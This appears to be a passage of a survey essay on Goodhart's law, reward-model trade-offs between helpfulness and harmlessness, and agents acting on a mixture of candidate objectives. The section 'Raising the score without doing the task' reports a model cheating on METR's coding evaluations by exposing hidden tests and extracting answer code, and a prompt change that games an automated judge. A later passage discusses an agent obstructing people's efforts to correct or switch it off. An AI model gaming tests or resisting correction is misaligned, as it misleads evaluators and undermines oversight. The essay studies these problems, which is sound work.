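That figure shows that the decline is neither rare nor universal in such worlds. It can't be used to estimate how often real proxies lead to a decline, because it depends on which proxies Karwowski and colleagues chose. If more of the ten mixtures had been close to the true reward, fewer would have produced a decline. The figure also counts small declines the same as large ones.

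Their explanation is geometric, as in the town budget example. They describe an agent's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. The expected total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action, so it is linear, like Ada's and Ben's scores. The set of possible frequencies has flat sides and corners, like the set of affordable plans.

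Suppose the official starts at (30, 30) and always moves in the direction that raises Ada's score fastest. The official adds slightly more parks than libraries until the money runs out at about (51, 49), by which point Ben's score has risen from 57 to 94.9. After that, the only way to raise Ada's score is to shift spending from libraries to parks, and Ben's score falls to 90 by (100, 0).

The same thing happens in a world with many states, except that the path may meet many sides. If the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees and the path starts inside the set, the first stretch always raises the true reward. The path must turn at each new side, and any turn may send it in a direction that lowers the true reward, though this is less likely when the angle between the rewards is small. These turns explain how the true reward can decline without random errors or unfamiliar situations.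 But real training follows the steepest path only approximately, and a large language model's feasible set is far too complicated to draw.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways the true reward can change as n grows in selection methods such as best-of-n. It can rise and then fall, rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then rise. Even an imperfect proxy can produce steady improvement, for example if its error is the same for every answer.

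Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that the best-of-n curve turns at most once, for any true reward that is bounded and never negative. As stated, this is too general. Suppose the top 0.01 per cent of answers by proxy score are good, the rest of the top 1 per cent are bad, the rest of the top 10 per cent are good, and all the others are bad. The chance that the winner is good is then:

| Candidates (n) | Chance of a good answer |
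|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 25 | 71% |
| 500 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 63% |

The curve rises, falls and rises again. The theorem does hold for best-of-n if true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. Without an assumption like this, a steady rise or fall over the tested range doesn't show what a harder search would do.

Khalaf and colleagues ran two kinds of experiment with small language models. In one, they generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and deliberately made the proxy wrong at the top of its range, so that true ("gold") scores there fell as proxy scores rose. The other experiment is stronger evidence because the proxy's errors came from training rather than being built into the design. They trained proxies with 44 million parameters on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with 25 per cent of the labels wrong, and used each proxy to select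 among 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. The gold score again rose and then fell, though here too it came from a reward model, which other researchers had trained on human preferences.

### Raising the score without doing the task

A language model writing answers to fixed questions has few ways to interfere with its scorer, but an AI agent that runs programs on a computer may be able to find out how a test works and get a high score without doing the task. This is causal Goodhart, like the teacher changing pupils' grades.

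METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR gives the model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

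METR defines cheating as getting a better result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's detected cheating rate was the highest METR had found in any public model tested with the same software.

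| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | |

METR regards none of these numbers as a robust measurement. The first method counts cheating as failure even on tasks the model could have solved honestly, so 11.3 hours may be too low. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR judged from other evidence that Sol was not much more capable than the best existing models.

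These results don't trace a curve of true value against optimisation pressure, and they don't show what in Sol's training led it to cheat. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. But the example does show a gap between score and task in a leading system, without a gold model standing in for the truth. (METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.)

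Optimising a model's instructions can open a similar gap even when the model stays the same. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a working system in which a language model looked for defects and explained its findings, and an automated judge checked the explanations. A change to the instructions led the model to use vocabulary that the judge was more likely to pass. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the model's precision in identifying defects stayed the same. This is a single case from one developer, and true performance failed to improve rather than getting worse.

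These studies mostly apply much less optimisation pressure than the theory considers, and none tests what happens when a very capable agent optimises a slightly wrong objective as hard as it can over a large set of outcomes. The largest best-of-n search covered 60,000 answers. If one answer in a billion had a disastrously inflated score, a search of that size would include one about once in 17,000 attempts. Reinforcement learning can go further, since each step starts from a model that earlier steps have changed, but Gao and colleagues didn't expect that the models in their experiments could deliberately manipulate the proxy. They warn that their curves may not hold for models that can. Karwowski and colleagues did optimise almost without limit, but only in tiny environments.

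### Training for helpfulness and harmlessness together

Developers usually want a language model to be both helpful and harmless. The two aims agree on most requests, such as a question about cooking, but they can conflict when somebody asks for something that is dangerous or only sounds dangerous. Researchers often find that training for one aim makes a model worse at the other, and they often describe this as a trade-off along a Pareto frontier, where neither can improve without the other getting worse. But the two scores can also move in opposite directions inside the frontier, because of the data or the training method, and then a better method could improve both.

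Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, looked for the conflict in the reward models themselves. They trained reward models from six small language models, using judgements of helpfulness, harmlessness, or both. Training each combination three times produced 54 reward models. They tested each one by having it pick the best answer from a pair or a small group.

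Tanwar and Atanasova measured what joint training loses by taking the test items that at least one of the two specialised models got right and calculating the share that the jointly trained model also got right. This "retention" averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tests and 0.62 on harmlessness tests. They conclude that the two objectives interfere with each other.

The numbers look worse than they are, because retention can be low when joint training has cost nothing. If all three models guessed at random between two answers, it would be 0.5. The accuracy scores on the helpfulness tests give a different picture:

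| Test | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions (AlpacaEval, hard) | 96% | 16% | 94% |
| Worse answer looks helpful (LLMBar, neighbour) | 23% | 74% | 21% |
| Simple average of all 17 tests | 51% | 44% | 50% |

On average, the jointly trained models are only one point behind the helpfulness specialists. Much of the low retention comes from trick questions like those in the second row, where the harmlessness specialists did best. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to misleading answers. But the harmlessness specialists also picked the worse answer in 84 per cent of the ordinary cases in the first row, so they may just have learned to mark down answers that look helpful.

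The evidence of a real loss is better for harmlessness. On one set of requests that a model should refuse, the harmlessness specialists were right 89 per cent of the time, yet retention was only 0.33. However, when a request only sounded dangerous and the model should have answered it, the specialists were right just 6 per cent of the time.

Tanwar and Atanasova then identified the neurons (the network's basic units) that were most active on each kind of data and switched them off. Switching off the harmlessness neurons in a harmlessness specialist lowered its accuracy on harmlessness tests by 12 points on average and slightly raised its accuracy on helpfulness tests. Switching off the helpfulness neurons in a helpfulness specialist lowered its accuracy on helpfulness tests by 7 points. The two groups shared nearly half of their neurons. When they copied the activity of these shared neurons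 from a specialist into a jointly trained model, activity from the helpfulness specialist and activity from the harmlessness specialist moved the model's scores in opposite directions.

This looks like a limit of the models and their training rather than a true frontier. Every test item has a right answer, and answering one request correctly doesn't prevent a model from refusing another, so a reward model could in principle pass both sets of tests. These models may have fallen short because the two aims compete for the same neurons. Larger models might have room to keep the aims apart, but Tanwar and Atanasova tested only small ones. They also didn't train any language model against their reward models, so the study doesn't show how much the interference would matter after optimisation.

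### Whether the ceiling can be raised

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* that the conflict between helpfulness and safety comes from the prompts, because a prompt about only one of these aims limits the combinations of the two that any answer can achieve. To support this, they had a model write 16, 32 and 64 answers to each prompt. Over 30 per cent of the answers to safety prompts got the lowest of five helpfulness scores, and writing more answers didn't improve the distribution of scores.

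They also selected training pairs from these answers and used a direct alignment method to train a model on both aims. The table gives the share of answers that were harmless and the share of comparisons in which the trained model's answers were judged more helpful than a baseline's. (The starting model scores 50 per cent on the second measure by definition.)

| Training | Harmless | Helpfulness win rate |
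|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47% | 50% |
| Safety only | 90% | 36% |
| Helpfulness only | 30% | 68% |
| One aim after the other, 64 answers per prompt | 97.5% | 46% |
| Both aims at once, 64 answers per prompt | 99.4% | 54% |

When both aims were pursued at once, 16 or 32 answers per prompt gave almost the same results as 64. Huang and colleagues infer that the prompt itself limits how good the results can be, but their evidence does not fully support this. Taking more samples from one model shows what that model readily produces. A better model might refuse a dangerous request while offering useful and safe advice that the first model would almost never write.

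Some results in the table are not on the frontier. Training on both aims at once produced a safer and more helpful model than training on one aim after the other or on safety alone. Only the model trained for helpfulness alone was more helpful, and it was far less safe. It is still unknown whether one model could reach both 99 per cent harmless answers and a 68 per cent win rate.

Huang and colleagues propose rewriting the training prompts to raise the limit on how well a model can meet several aims at once. Their method finds prompts that the model usually answers unhelpfully, and has a language model combine each with a different kind of request. It keeps the new prompts that produce both acceptable and unacceptable answers, and builds training pairs from the answers that differ most. They report an average improvement of 4.6 per cent when training for the aims together, and gains of 5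 to 12.4 per cent on single aims when training for one after another, with harmlessness above 97 per cent in the latter case.

If these gains hold up, they count against the strongest version of the claim. Changing the training prompts doesn't change what is achievable on the test prompts, so the earlier ceiling must have come at least partly from the training data. But the claim is right about some prompts. Rewriting other prompts won't remove the conflict in a request for a working poison recipe, because no answer can be both harmless and exactly what the user asked for.

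The training procedure can also make two objectives conflict even when some change to the model would improve both. A model learns by repeatedly adjusting its parameters in small steps. Each objective's gradient gives the direction in which a small step changes that objective most. Two objectives have conflicting gradients when the best step for one makes the other worse.

Suppose a model has only two parameters. The gradient, which is the direction of fastest improvement, is (4, 0) for helpfulness and (−1, 1) for harmlessness. To find how a small step changes an objective, we multiply each number in the step by the matching number in that objective's gradient and add the results. A step along the average of the two gradients, (1.5, 0.5), changes helpfulness by 4 × 1.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 6 units and harmlessness by −1 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5 = −1 unit. A step of (1, 2) would improve both, helpfulness by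 4 units and harmlessness by 1. Averaging makes harmlessness worse because the helpfulness gradient is longer and so has more influence on the average.

Conflicting gradients don't show that a model has reached the frontier. With two objectives, some small step improves both unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one of them is zero. A point where no small step improves both is called Pareto critical. Every point on the frontier is Pareto critical when training can move freely in all directions, but a Pareto-critical point can lie well inside the frontier, just as the top of a hill may not be the highest point in a country.

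*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts an existing method that searches near the average gradient for the step that most helps whichever objective gains least. In the example, if the step may differ from the average gradient by up to half that gradient's length, the method picks about (0.94, 1.06). The effect on helpfulness falls from 6 to 3.8, and the effect on harmlessness rises from −1 to 0.1.

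In language models, this correction can go too far and favour an objective to which the user gave little weight. Chen and colleagues therefore limit each objective's influence on the correction to the weight that the user chose. (An alternative, which Agnihotri (2025) develops in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, is to set floors for all objectives but one.)

Chen and colleagues prove that any point at which their training settles is Pareto critical, but a Pareto-critical point need not be on the Pareto frontier. The gradient of the ordinary weighted sum is also zero wherever their training settles, so plain averaging could in principle have stopped there too. The case that the corrected steps lead to better compromises therefore rests on the experiments, in which they report better trade-offs than earlier methods on summarisation and safety tasks, with models from three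 families. Where a new method improves both scores, the older method had stopped short of the frontier.

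## Acting on a mixture of possible objectives

The developers in these studies knew that they wanted both helpfulness and harmlessness. An agent can also face several objectives because it doesn't know which one is its own. It gives each of these candidate objectives a credence, and the credences add up to 1. Suppose for now that the agent can't learn more before it acts, and that the candidates are already on a shared scale.

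The standard rule treats this uncertainty like any other. If the candidates are u₁, u₂ and so on, with credences p₁, p₂ and so on, the agent chooses the outcome x that maximises

p₁u₁(x) + p₂u₂(x) + …

This credence-weighted sum is the expected utility of x over the agent's possible objectives. An official who gives a credence of 0.51 to Ada's weights and 0.49 to Ben's therefore maximises 0.951x + 0.949y. This is also linear in parks and libraries, so the official puts the whole budget into parks, just as if Ada were certainly right.

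### Why uncertainty alone does not moderate an agent

Suppose an agent can press a button that makes a paperclip or a button that destroys one. The agent is 51 per cent sure that each paperclip is worth 1 and 49 per cent sure that each is worth −1. Making one has an expected value of 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02, so the agent presses the first button every time, rather than pressing the second 49 per cent of the time. It behaves exactly like an agent that is certain each paperclip is worth 0.02.

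Diminishing returns wouldn't help. If n paperclips are worth √n on one candidate objective and −√n on the other, the weighted sum is 0.02√n, which still increases with n, so the agent would still make as many as possible. Uncertainty makes paperclips matter less relative to other things. If the agent is also certain that a staple is worth 0.05, and a staple takes the same effort, it will make staples.

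In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) studies a case in which the candidate objectives are different but not opposite. A robot can move one square left or right each turn, or stay where it is. One candidate gives it a reward of 1 for each turn on a left-hand square, L, and the other gives it 1 for each turn on a right-hand square, R. The square between them earns nothing. The robot has 50.1 per cent credence in the first candidate, so it goes to L and stays there for ever.

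Take credences of 0.51 and 0.49 and a limit of 100 turns, and ignore the turns spent crossing the middle. If the robot spends n turns on L and the rest on R, its expected utility is

0.51n + 0.49(100 − n) = 49 + 0.02n

This rises with n, so the robot spends all 100 turns on L and none on R. Now suppose that n turns on a square are worth √n in total. The robot then maximises

0.51√n + 0.49√(100 − n)

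The agent does best when one more turn on either square would add the same expected value. If it spends n turns on L, this happens when n/(100 − n) equals (0.51/0.49)², which gives about 52 turns on L and 48 on R.

Armstrong uses a gentler form of diminishing returns, in which the nth turn on a square is worth 1/(log n + 1). The table shows the best division of 100 turns under all three assumptions, listing L first and using natural logarithms.

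| Credence in L | Linear | Armstrong's version | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0 and 100 | 45 and 55 | 48 and 52 |
| 0.51 | 100 and 0 | 55 and 45 | 52 and 48 |
| 0.60 | 100 and 0 | 86 and 14 | 69 and 31 |
| 0.75 | 100 and 0 | 98 and 2 | 90 and 10 |
| 0.90 | 100 and 0 | 100 and 0 | 99 and 1 |

With linear rewards, a change in credence from 0.49 to 0.51 reverses the whole plan. With either kind of diminishing returns, the same change shifts only a few turns from one square to the other. In Armstrong's version, a robot with a credence of 0.90 in L would not try R until it had spent about 3,000 turns on L. But if the robot can run without limit and discounts later rewards, he finds it will keep returning to both squares forever, provided neither credence is zero.

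### Agreement before anyone knows the credences

Armstrong argues that in one sense both sides would accept the robot staying on L for ever, though this seems unfair when the other candidate is almost as likely to be right. Imagine two people, one who cares only about turns on L and one who cares only about turns on R. They know that the robot will find one candidate slightly more likely, but not which, and they think both results are equally probable.

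With linear rewards, a robot that goes to the more likely square and stays there gives each person an even chance of 100 turns or none, for an average of 50. A robot that keeps walking back and forth wastes half its turns in the middle and gives each person 25. Both people therefore prefer the extreme policy of staying on one square, but only because the other robot wastes so many turns. A robot that crosses just once, halfway through, gives each person almost 50, so linear rewards make the extreme policy acceptable but not much better than sharing.

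Under square-root rewards, the same two people would reject the extreme policy because it would give each an average of 5, while an even split would give each about 7.1.

They stop agreeing when they learn the credences. The person who wants turns on R now knows that the robot won't provide any, and would prefer it to go right or, failing that, to alternate. Similarly, two people can both have good reason to toss a coin for a concert ticket, but the loser will still wish afterwards that they had settled it differently.

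This argument gives the losing side a reason to accept the result only if that side had a fair chance of winning. Suppose the robot's way of forming beliefs favours L nine times out of ten, whichever candidate is right. The person who wants R then expects 10 turns from the extreme policy and almost 50 from an even split, and so has no reason to agree to the extreme policy. People worried about AI often suspect that the right objective is like R, with the AI's way of forming beliefs biased against it.

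### When to trust the mixture

Armstrong concludes that people needn't unduly fear an agent that maximises a mixture if four conditions hold. One is that the agent maximises the weighted sum, not just the most likely candidate. Both rules lead the robot to the same choice, because time on one square is worth nothing under the other candidate and both squares are equally easy to reach. The rules can lead to different choices when an agent has three candidates, with credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A plan that scores 1 on the most likely candidate and 0 on the others has an expected utility of 0.4, while a plan that scores 0.6 on all three has an expected utility of 0.6. An agent that considered only the most likely candidate would choose the first plan.

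The agent must also normalise the candidates, or it will put its effort into whichever one can reach the biggest numbers. Armstrong compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the prize. The town's faulty spreadsheet is one such candidate, because it copies Ben's scores but returns 1,000 for plans that spend almost nothing. An official who mixes it with Ben's true scores will adopt such a plan once their credence in the spreadsheet passes 10 per cent. Dividing each candidate's scores by its highest score before mixing them raises that threshold to 53 per cent.

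The candidate objectives must also include any diminishing returns in the right objective. Armstrong thinks much of the fear of Goodhart's law arises because people know that human values have diminishing returns but consider only linear objectives. A universe with twice as much friendship but no fun, for example, is worse than one with both. He expects that if two small changes cancel out in value, making both a million times larger will typically make the world much worse.

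A reader's comment on *When Goodharting is optimal* points out that the exact rate at which returns diminish may be hard to learn, and that candidates whose returns diminish slowly tend to dominate an average. Suppose an agent divides 100 units between friendship, a, and fun, b, and gives equal credence to two candidate objectives, √a + √b and 2a + b. If it maximises their average without rescaling them, it puts 99.8 units into friendship, and it loses 26 per cent of the available value if the square roots are right. Armstrong replies that the agent should renormalise. If it first divides each function by its highest achievable score, it puts 84 units into friendship and loses 7 or 8 per cent, depending on which candidate is right.

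Armstrong thinks the hardest condition to meet is that the right objective is among the candidates and its credence isn't unusually penalised. Learning methods often favour simple explanations, and human values are probably not simple. A common rule halves an objective's credence for each extra binary digit in its description, so an objective that takes 20 more digits than its rival starts with about a millionth of the rival's credence. Armstrong says relying on the mixture in such a case would be foolish. The designer should make the right objective more likely or, as a second best, force the agent to treat the candidates more equally. If the right objective isn't a candidate at all, no choice of credences will help.

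### Building in the knowledge that proxies fail

Designers who can't write down the right objective usually know something about how their attempts go wrong. Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* (2019) is about what an agent can do with the least possible knowledge of this kind. The true objective is U = V + W, where V is a proxy the agent knows and W is an error it doesn't. If any error is as likely as its opposite, the errors cancel and the expected value of U is V, so the agent maximises the proxy as if it were perfect.

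But people who worry about a proxy don't think the errors are symmetric. Armstrong gives the example of a factory that should make nails, with straight pieces of metal as the proxy. Here W is the number of nails minus the number of pieces. Reversing the error turns the true objective into twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails, which nobody would want. So the designer can tell the agent that fully maximising V is worse for U than some default policy. In symbols, with π₀ for the default and π* for the policy that maximises V, this means

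E(W | π₀) − E(W | π*) > E(V | π*) − E(V | π₀)

The right-hand side can't be negative, so the expected error must be lower under π* than under the default, by more than the proxy gains. Suppose π* raises V by 10 and changes the error by +20 or −20 with equal probability. The expected gain in U is 10, so the agent picks π*. Once it learns that π* is worse than the default, only −20 remains possible, and the expected change in U is −10. A more powerful agent can raise V further, which makes the restriction stronger.

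This protects less than it seems to, because the agent learns about only one policy. A commenter notes that if W could be almost anything, the agent can look for a very different policy that it has learned nothing about and that also scores extremely high on V. A respondent concedes that one bit of information can't do very much.

Another comment adds that an agent that knows its proxy will eventually fail still wouldn't know when to stop raising it. As in the town, raising the proxy may help until the spare resources run out and do harm afterwards.

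In *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019), Armstrong tries to give an agent more information about what people value. In the example, a robot crosses a grid to reach a flag and loses 1 point a turn until it gets there. If it is told only that it will lose 100 points for running over a baby, it avoids the baby but smashes some vases, which people also valued. Armstrong wants the robot to treat the baby as one example of the things it shouldn't crush. It learns that people value about one in six kinds of object, at 10 points each, so it expects to lose about 1.7 points for hitting an unfamiliar object. In one layout, its best route takes 9 turns and hits two such objects, for an expected score of about −12.3.

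People may be overconfident about their own lists, so the robot should correct for that too. Suppose they first say they value one object in twelve, then one in nine, then one in six, but they actually value one in three. A robot that has noticed the pattern can go straight to one in three. The expected loss from hitting an object then doubles to 3.3 points, and the robot takes a route that risks hitting only one. It is cautious partly because of its uncertainty and partly because of the layout, where a detour spares an object under every candidate objective and takes only a few extra turns.

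### Whether a mixture is just another proxy

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), the AI safety researcher Abram Demski questions why a weighted sum of slightly wrong objectives should be any safer to optimise than one of them, since the sum is also slightly wrong. The sum may withstand more optimisation before it fails, but Demski sees that as a difference of degree. He also points out that a credence sets the rate at which the agent trades one candidate objective against another, rather than reserving a share of the resources for each. The right objective might therefore need a credence above one half to be guaranteed any influence on what the agent does.

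If every candidate objective ranges from 0 to 1 over the feasible set and the right one has credence p, one outcome may score 1 on the right objective and 0 on all the others, while another scores the reverse. Their expected utilities are p and 1 − p, so the agent picks the second if p is below one half. If p is above one half, the agent's choice is guaranteed a minimum score on the right objective. The best outcome by that objective has an expected utility of at least p, and an outcome that scores only t on it has at most pt + 1 − p, so the agent can choose the second outcome only if t is at least (2p − 1)/p. This minimum is about 0.04 at a credence of 0.51 and 0.89 at a credence of 0.9.

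Armstrong answers, in the discussion of *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, that the worst case arises only if the right objective is roughly linear in resources. With square-root rewards and a credence of 0.1, the right square gets about 1.2 turns out of 100, and so 11 per cent of its highest possible value. If value were logarithmic, the share of turns would equal the credence, so it would get 10 turns. Another possible protection, according to a different comment, is that candidate objectives learned from the same evidence should agree about a good deal. That makes it harder to satisfy most of them while ruining one, though nobody in the discussion turned this into a proof.

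Demski worries more about where the agent's credences come from. Maximising expected utility is clearly right if the true objective is drawn from the agent's distribution. *AISC team report* (2023), by a group studying agents that optimise less than fully, likewise treats such restraint as unnecessary when an agent has well-calibrated beliefs about the true utility function. (Beliefs are calibrated if, for example, claims given a credence of 70 per cent are true 70 per cent of the time.) But an agent can only check its calibration on the kinds of outcome it has met, and strong optimisation leads to other kinds. Demski therefore accepts that calibrated learning deals with much of regressional Goodhart, but not with extremal Goodhart.

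### Gains from trade and the shape of the frontier

Some outcomes do fairly well on several candidates, and these can make a mixture much safer. Armstrong adds a row of squares to the robot's world. One of them, LR, is worth 0.7 a turn under the left candidate and 0.5 under the right one. With credences of 0.51 and 0.49, LR has an expected value of 0.602 a turn, compared with 0.51 for L. The robot goes to LR and stays there, although each candidate has a higher-scoring square. It would choose L only if its credence in the left candidate were above 0.625.

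In a less favourable world, one square scores 1.5 on the left candidate and −0.1 on the right one. Its expected value is 0.716, so the robot goes there, even though doing nothing would have been better on the right candidate. Armstrong first described such cases as negative-sum, but corrected the post after a reader pointed out that the two scores here add up to 1.4, more than the 1.2 available at LR. The harm arises because an outcome that is very good on one candidate is bad on the other, which can happen even when the total is high.

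Whether an agent unsure of its objective should compromise between the candidates depends on how many resources the compromise takes. One comment on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* describes an AI system that thinks it equally likely that it should make paperclips or staples. An object that works as both is worth one unit under either objective, while a plain paperclip or staple is worth half a unit in expectation. The system will therefore make the hybrid if it takes less than twice the material of a paperclip or staple. If the hybrid takes more, the system will fill the world with whichever plain object takes less material and make none of the other.

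These results follow from the shape of the Pareto frontier, drawn with the candidates' scores as its axes. With linear rewards, the robot's two scores add up to 100, so the frontier is a straight line and almost any difference in credence makes the robot choose one end. With square-root rewards, the same 100 turns give scores whose squares add up to 100, so the frontier is a quarter-circle. Diminishing returns make its middle bulge outwards, so a small error in the credences has a small effect, as does a small error in a proxy's weights. Where the frontier bends inwards, as it does for the workshop that makes chairs and tables, maximising a mixture leads to a point away from the middle even at equal credences.

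Armstrong expects flat frontiers more often when objectives are antagonistic than when they merely compete for resources. Parks and libraries compete for resources: money spent on parks leaves less for libraries but doesn't make existing libraries worse. His example of antagonism is keeping people happy versus negative utilitarianism, the view that morality requires only reducing suffering. A negative utilitarian might prefer a world without people, which is about the worst result for anyone who wants people to be happy.

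### Planning for the worst candidate

A more cautious agent could ignore the credences and maximise its lowest score across the candidate objectives. With linear rewards, the robot would split its time equally between L and R even if it were 99 per cent sure of L. Its expected score would be 50 instead of 99.

In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong argues that this rule can go badly wrong because it contains no information about trade-offs. Suppose that one of a trillion trillion features is essential to a good future and the agent doesn't know which. The cautious rule makes the agent act as if every one of them were essential. If one is already lost, the agent will give up nearly everything else of value for a tiny chance of restoring it. A weighted sum would also penalise the loss of a feature that might be essential, but in proportion to the chance that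 it is.

Armstrong's main argument is that anyone with a good reason to use the minimum can build that reason into the mixture, where the agent can weigh it against other things. He admits that he hasn't fully proved this. A practical argument for the minimum is that designers may make mistakes when they try to write down every trade-off. Armstrong thinks a mixture can tolerate some of these mistakes. If the designer misjudges what proportion of features matter, parts of the sum are merely too large or too small. But leaving out an essential feature, or treating it as merely nice to have, can still lead to disaster.

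### The cost of permanent hedging

In a comment on *Defeating Goodhart*, Wei Dai asked whether the agent's uncertainty would ever end. If it didn't, he argued, the agent would keep devoting resources to things people might value but actually don't, and the value lost by not using those resources elsewhere could be astronomical.

The size of the loss again depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose there are 100 equally likely candidates, each with a different use for the same resources, and the agent gives each of them 1 per cent. If value is linear in the share of resources, s, the right objective achieves 1 per cent of its maximum value. If value is proportional to the square root of s, it achieves 10 per cent. If value is 1 − exp(−1000s), it achieves over 99.99 per cent.

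Even in the linear case, though, the loss comes from the agent's uncertainty rather than from hedging. An agent that staked everything on one candidate would have a 1 per cent chance of being right, so its expected value would also be 1 per cent. The agent could recover the other 99 per cent only by finding out which objective is right. In the other two cases, staking everything on one candidate would be much worse than hedging.

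Armstrong replied to Dai that the uncertainty he had in mind would never fully go away, because some human concepts have no exact boundaries to discover. He was willing to accept a known loss to avoid the likely failure of maximising a single best guess, especially since he believes extra resources add less and less to human value. If the best guess has a 10 per cent chance of being right and is worthless otherwise, a hedge that reliably keeps 30 per cent of the value is better.

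This calculation doesn't answer another objection from Dai, that an agent with a fixed mixture would have no reason to help people work out what they value. It might even obstruct them, because once their values became clearer they would want to switch it off or change its objective. If people could still do that, Dai argued, most of the safety would come from their ability to correct the agent. Armstrong said that he wasn't proposing a design for an agent that accepts correction. He was also working on ways to learn people's actual values, and saw the fixed mixture as a fallback for when learning had gone as far as it could.

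## Comparing how strongly an agent wants different things

The mixtures so far put all the candidate objectives on a shared scale, but an agent's preferences don't supply one. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, give an example of how much the choice of scale matters. A runaway trolley is heading for X people, and an agent at a railway switch can divert it onto a track where one person is standing. One candidate objective, a simple utilitarianism, subtracts 1 for each person harmed. The other, a simple deontology (a morality of rules), subtracts 1 if the agent causes harm by diverting the trolley and nothing if the agent stands by.

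An agent that gives the candidates equal credence and maximises the weighted sum of their scores diverts the trolley only to save more than 2 people. Multiplying the deontological candidate's scores by ten doesn't change that candidate's preferences, but the agent then diverts the trolley only to save more than 11 people. So those preferences don't determine how many people the agent should let come to harm rather than break the rule.

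Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparison, since their candidates are usually moral theories. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord report in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that several philosophers think such comparisons are never or almost never possible, and that these philosophers take this as a strong reason to reject the weighted sum.

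### The two-envelope problem

Suppose the town official thinks a unit of libraries is equally likely to be worth a tenth as much as a unit of parks or ten times as much. Measured in parks, a unit of libraries is worth 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.05 on average, so the official should spend everything on libraries. But measured in libraries, a unit of parks is worth either 10 or 0.1, which also averages 5.05, so the official should spend everything on parks.

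The problem takes its name from a puzzle about two sealed envelopes, one of which contains twice as much money as the other. Whichever envelope you hold, the other seems to contain 1.25 times as much on average. The mistake is to treat the amount in your hand as the same whether it is the smaller or the larger. If the envelopes contain £10 and £20, swapping is equally likely to gain £10 or lose £10. The official can't settle the matter this way, because there is no common unit, like the pound, for comparing the gains and losses.

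| Unit | Libraries worth less: parks, libraries | Libraries worth more: parks, libraries | Average: parks, libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit of parks | 1 and 0.1 | 1 and 10 | 1 and 5.05 |
| One unit of libraries | 10 and 1 | 0.1 and 1 | 5.05 and 1 |

We get the lower row from the upper one by multiplying one candidate's scores by 10 and dividing the other's by 10. Neither change affects a candidate's preferences, but together they make the first candidate count 100 times as much relative to the second. Using parks as the unit assumes that a park matters equally whichever candidate is right. That would be reasonable if the official knew how much parks matter and was unsure only about libraries. If the official is unsure about both, the ratio doesn't contain enough information to decide.

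One symmetrical solution gives each candidate's favourite good a value of 1. Parks and libraries then both average 0.55, and the official is indifferent. But this too is an assumption about how the candidates compare.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss a moral case with the same structure. Average utilitarianism judges a population by its average well-being, and total utilitarianism by the sum. Suppose a world has 8 billion people with an average well-being of 1, and a policy would halve the average but quadruple the population. If we scale the two views to agree about worlds with one person, the policy loses 0.5 on the average view and gains 8 billion on the total view. An official in that world should then adopt the policy even if their credence in the total view is only about one in 16 billion. If we instead scale the views to agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, the gain shrinks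 to 8 × 10⁻⁹¹, and almost any credence in the average view is enough to reject the policy.

Even when two objectives seem to share a natural unit, using it to compare them can produce results that people find hard to accept. Suppose an agent is 99.9999 per cent sure of utilitarianism and gives the rest of its credence to a view on which lives have the same value but a lie is as bad as 10¹⁰⁰ deaths. A lie is then as bad in expectation as 10⁹⁴ deaths, so the agent shouldn't lie even to save billions of people. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this conclusion perverse. They propose a principle of "equal say", by which objectives with equal credence should have equal influence on decisions. They also give the obvious reply that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, so if a theory has higher stakes, the agent should represent them as higher. The three of them disagree about whether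 we can learn anything from equal say about how theories really compare. The principle is easier to defend as a rule for cases in which no true comparison exists.

### Range, variance and the gap between best and average

To give each candidate objective equal influence, an agent can rescale their scores until some measure of spread is the same for all. Three such measures are the range (best score minus worst), the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) and the gap between the best option's score and the average score. These measures can lead to three different decisions even when the agent has only four options and two candidate objectives with equal credence, one scoring the options 1, 0, 0, 0 and the other 0, 1, 1, 0.

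| Measure made equal | Its size for 1, 0, 0, 0 | Its size for 0, 1, 1, 0 | Option 1 after rescaling | Options 2 and 3 after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Variance (shown as standard deviation) | 0.43 | 0.50 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
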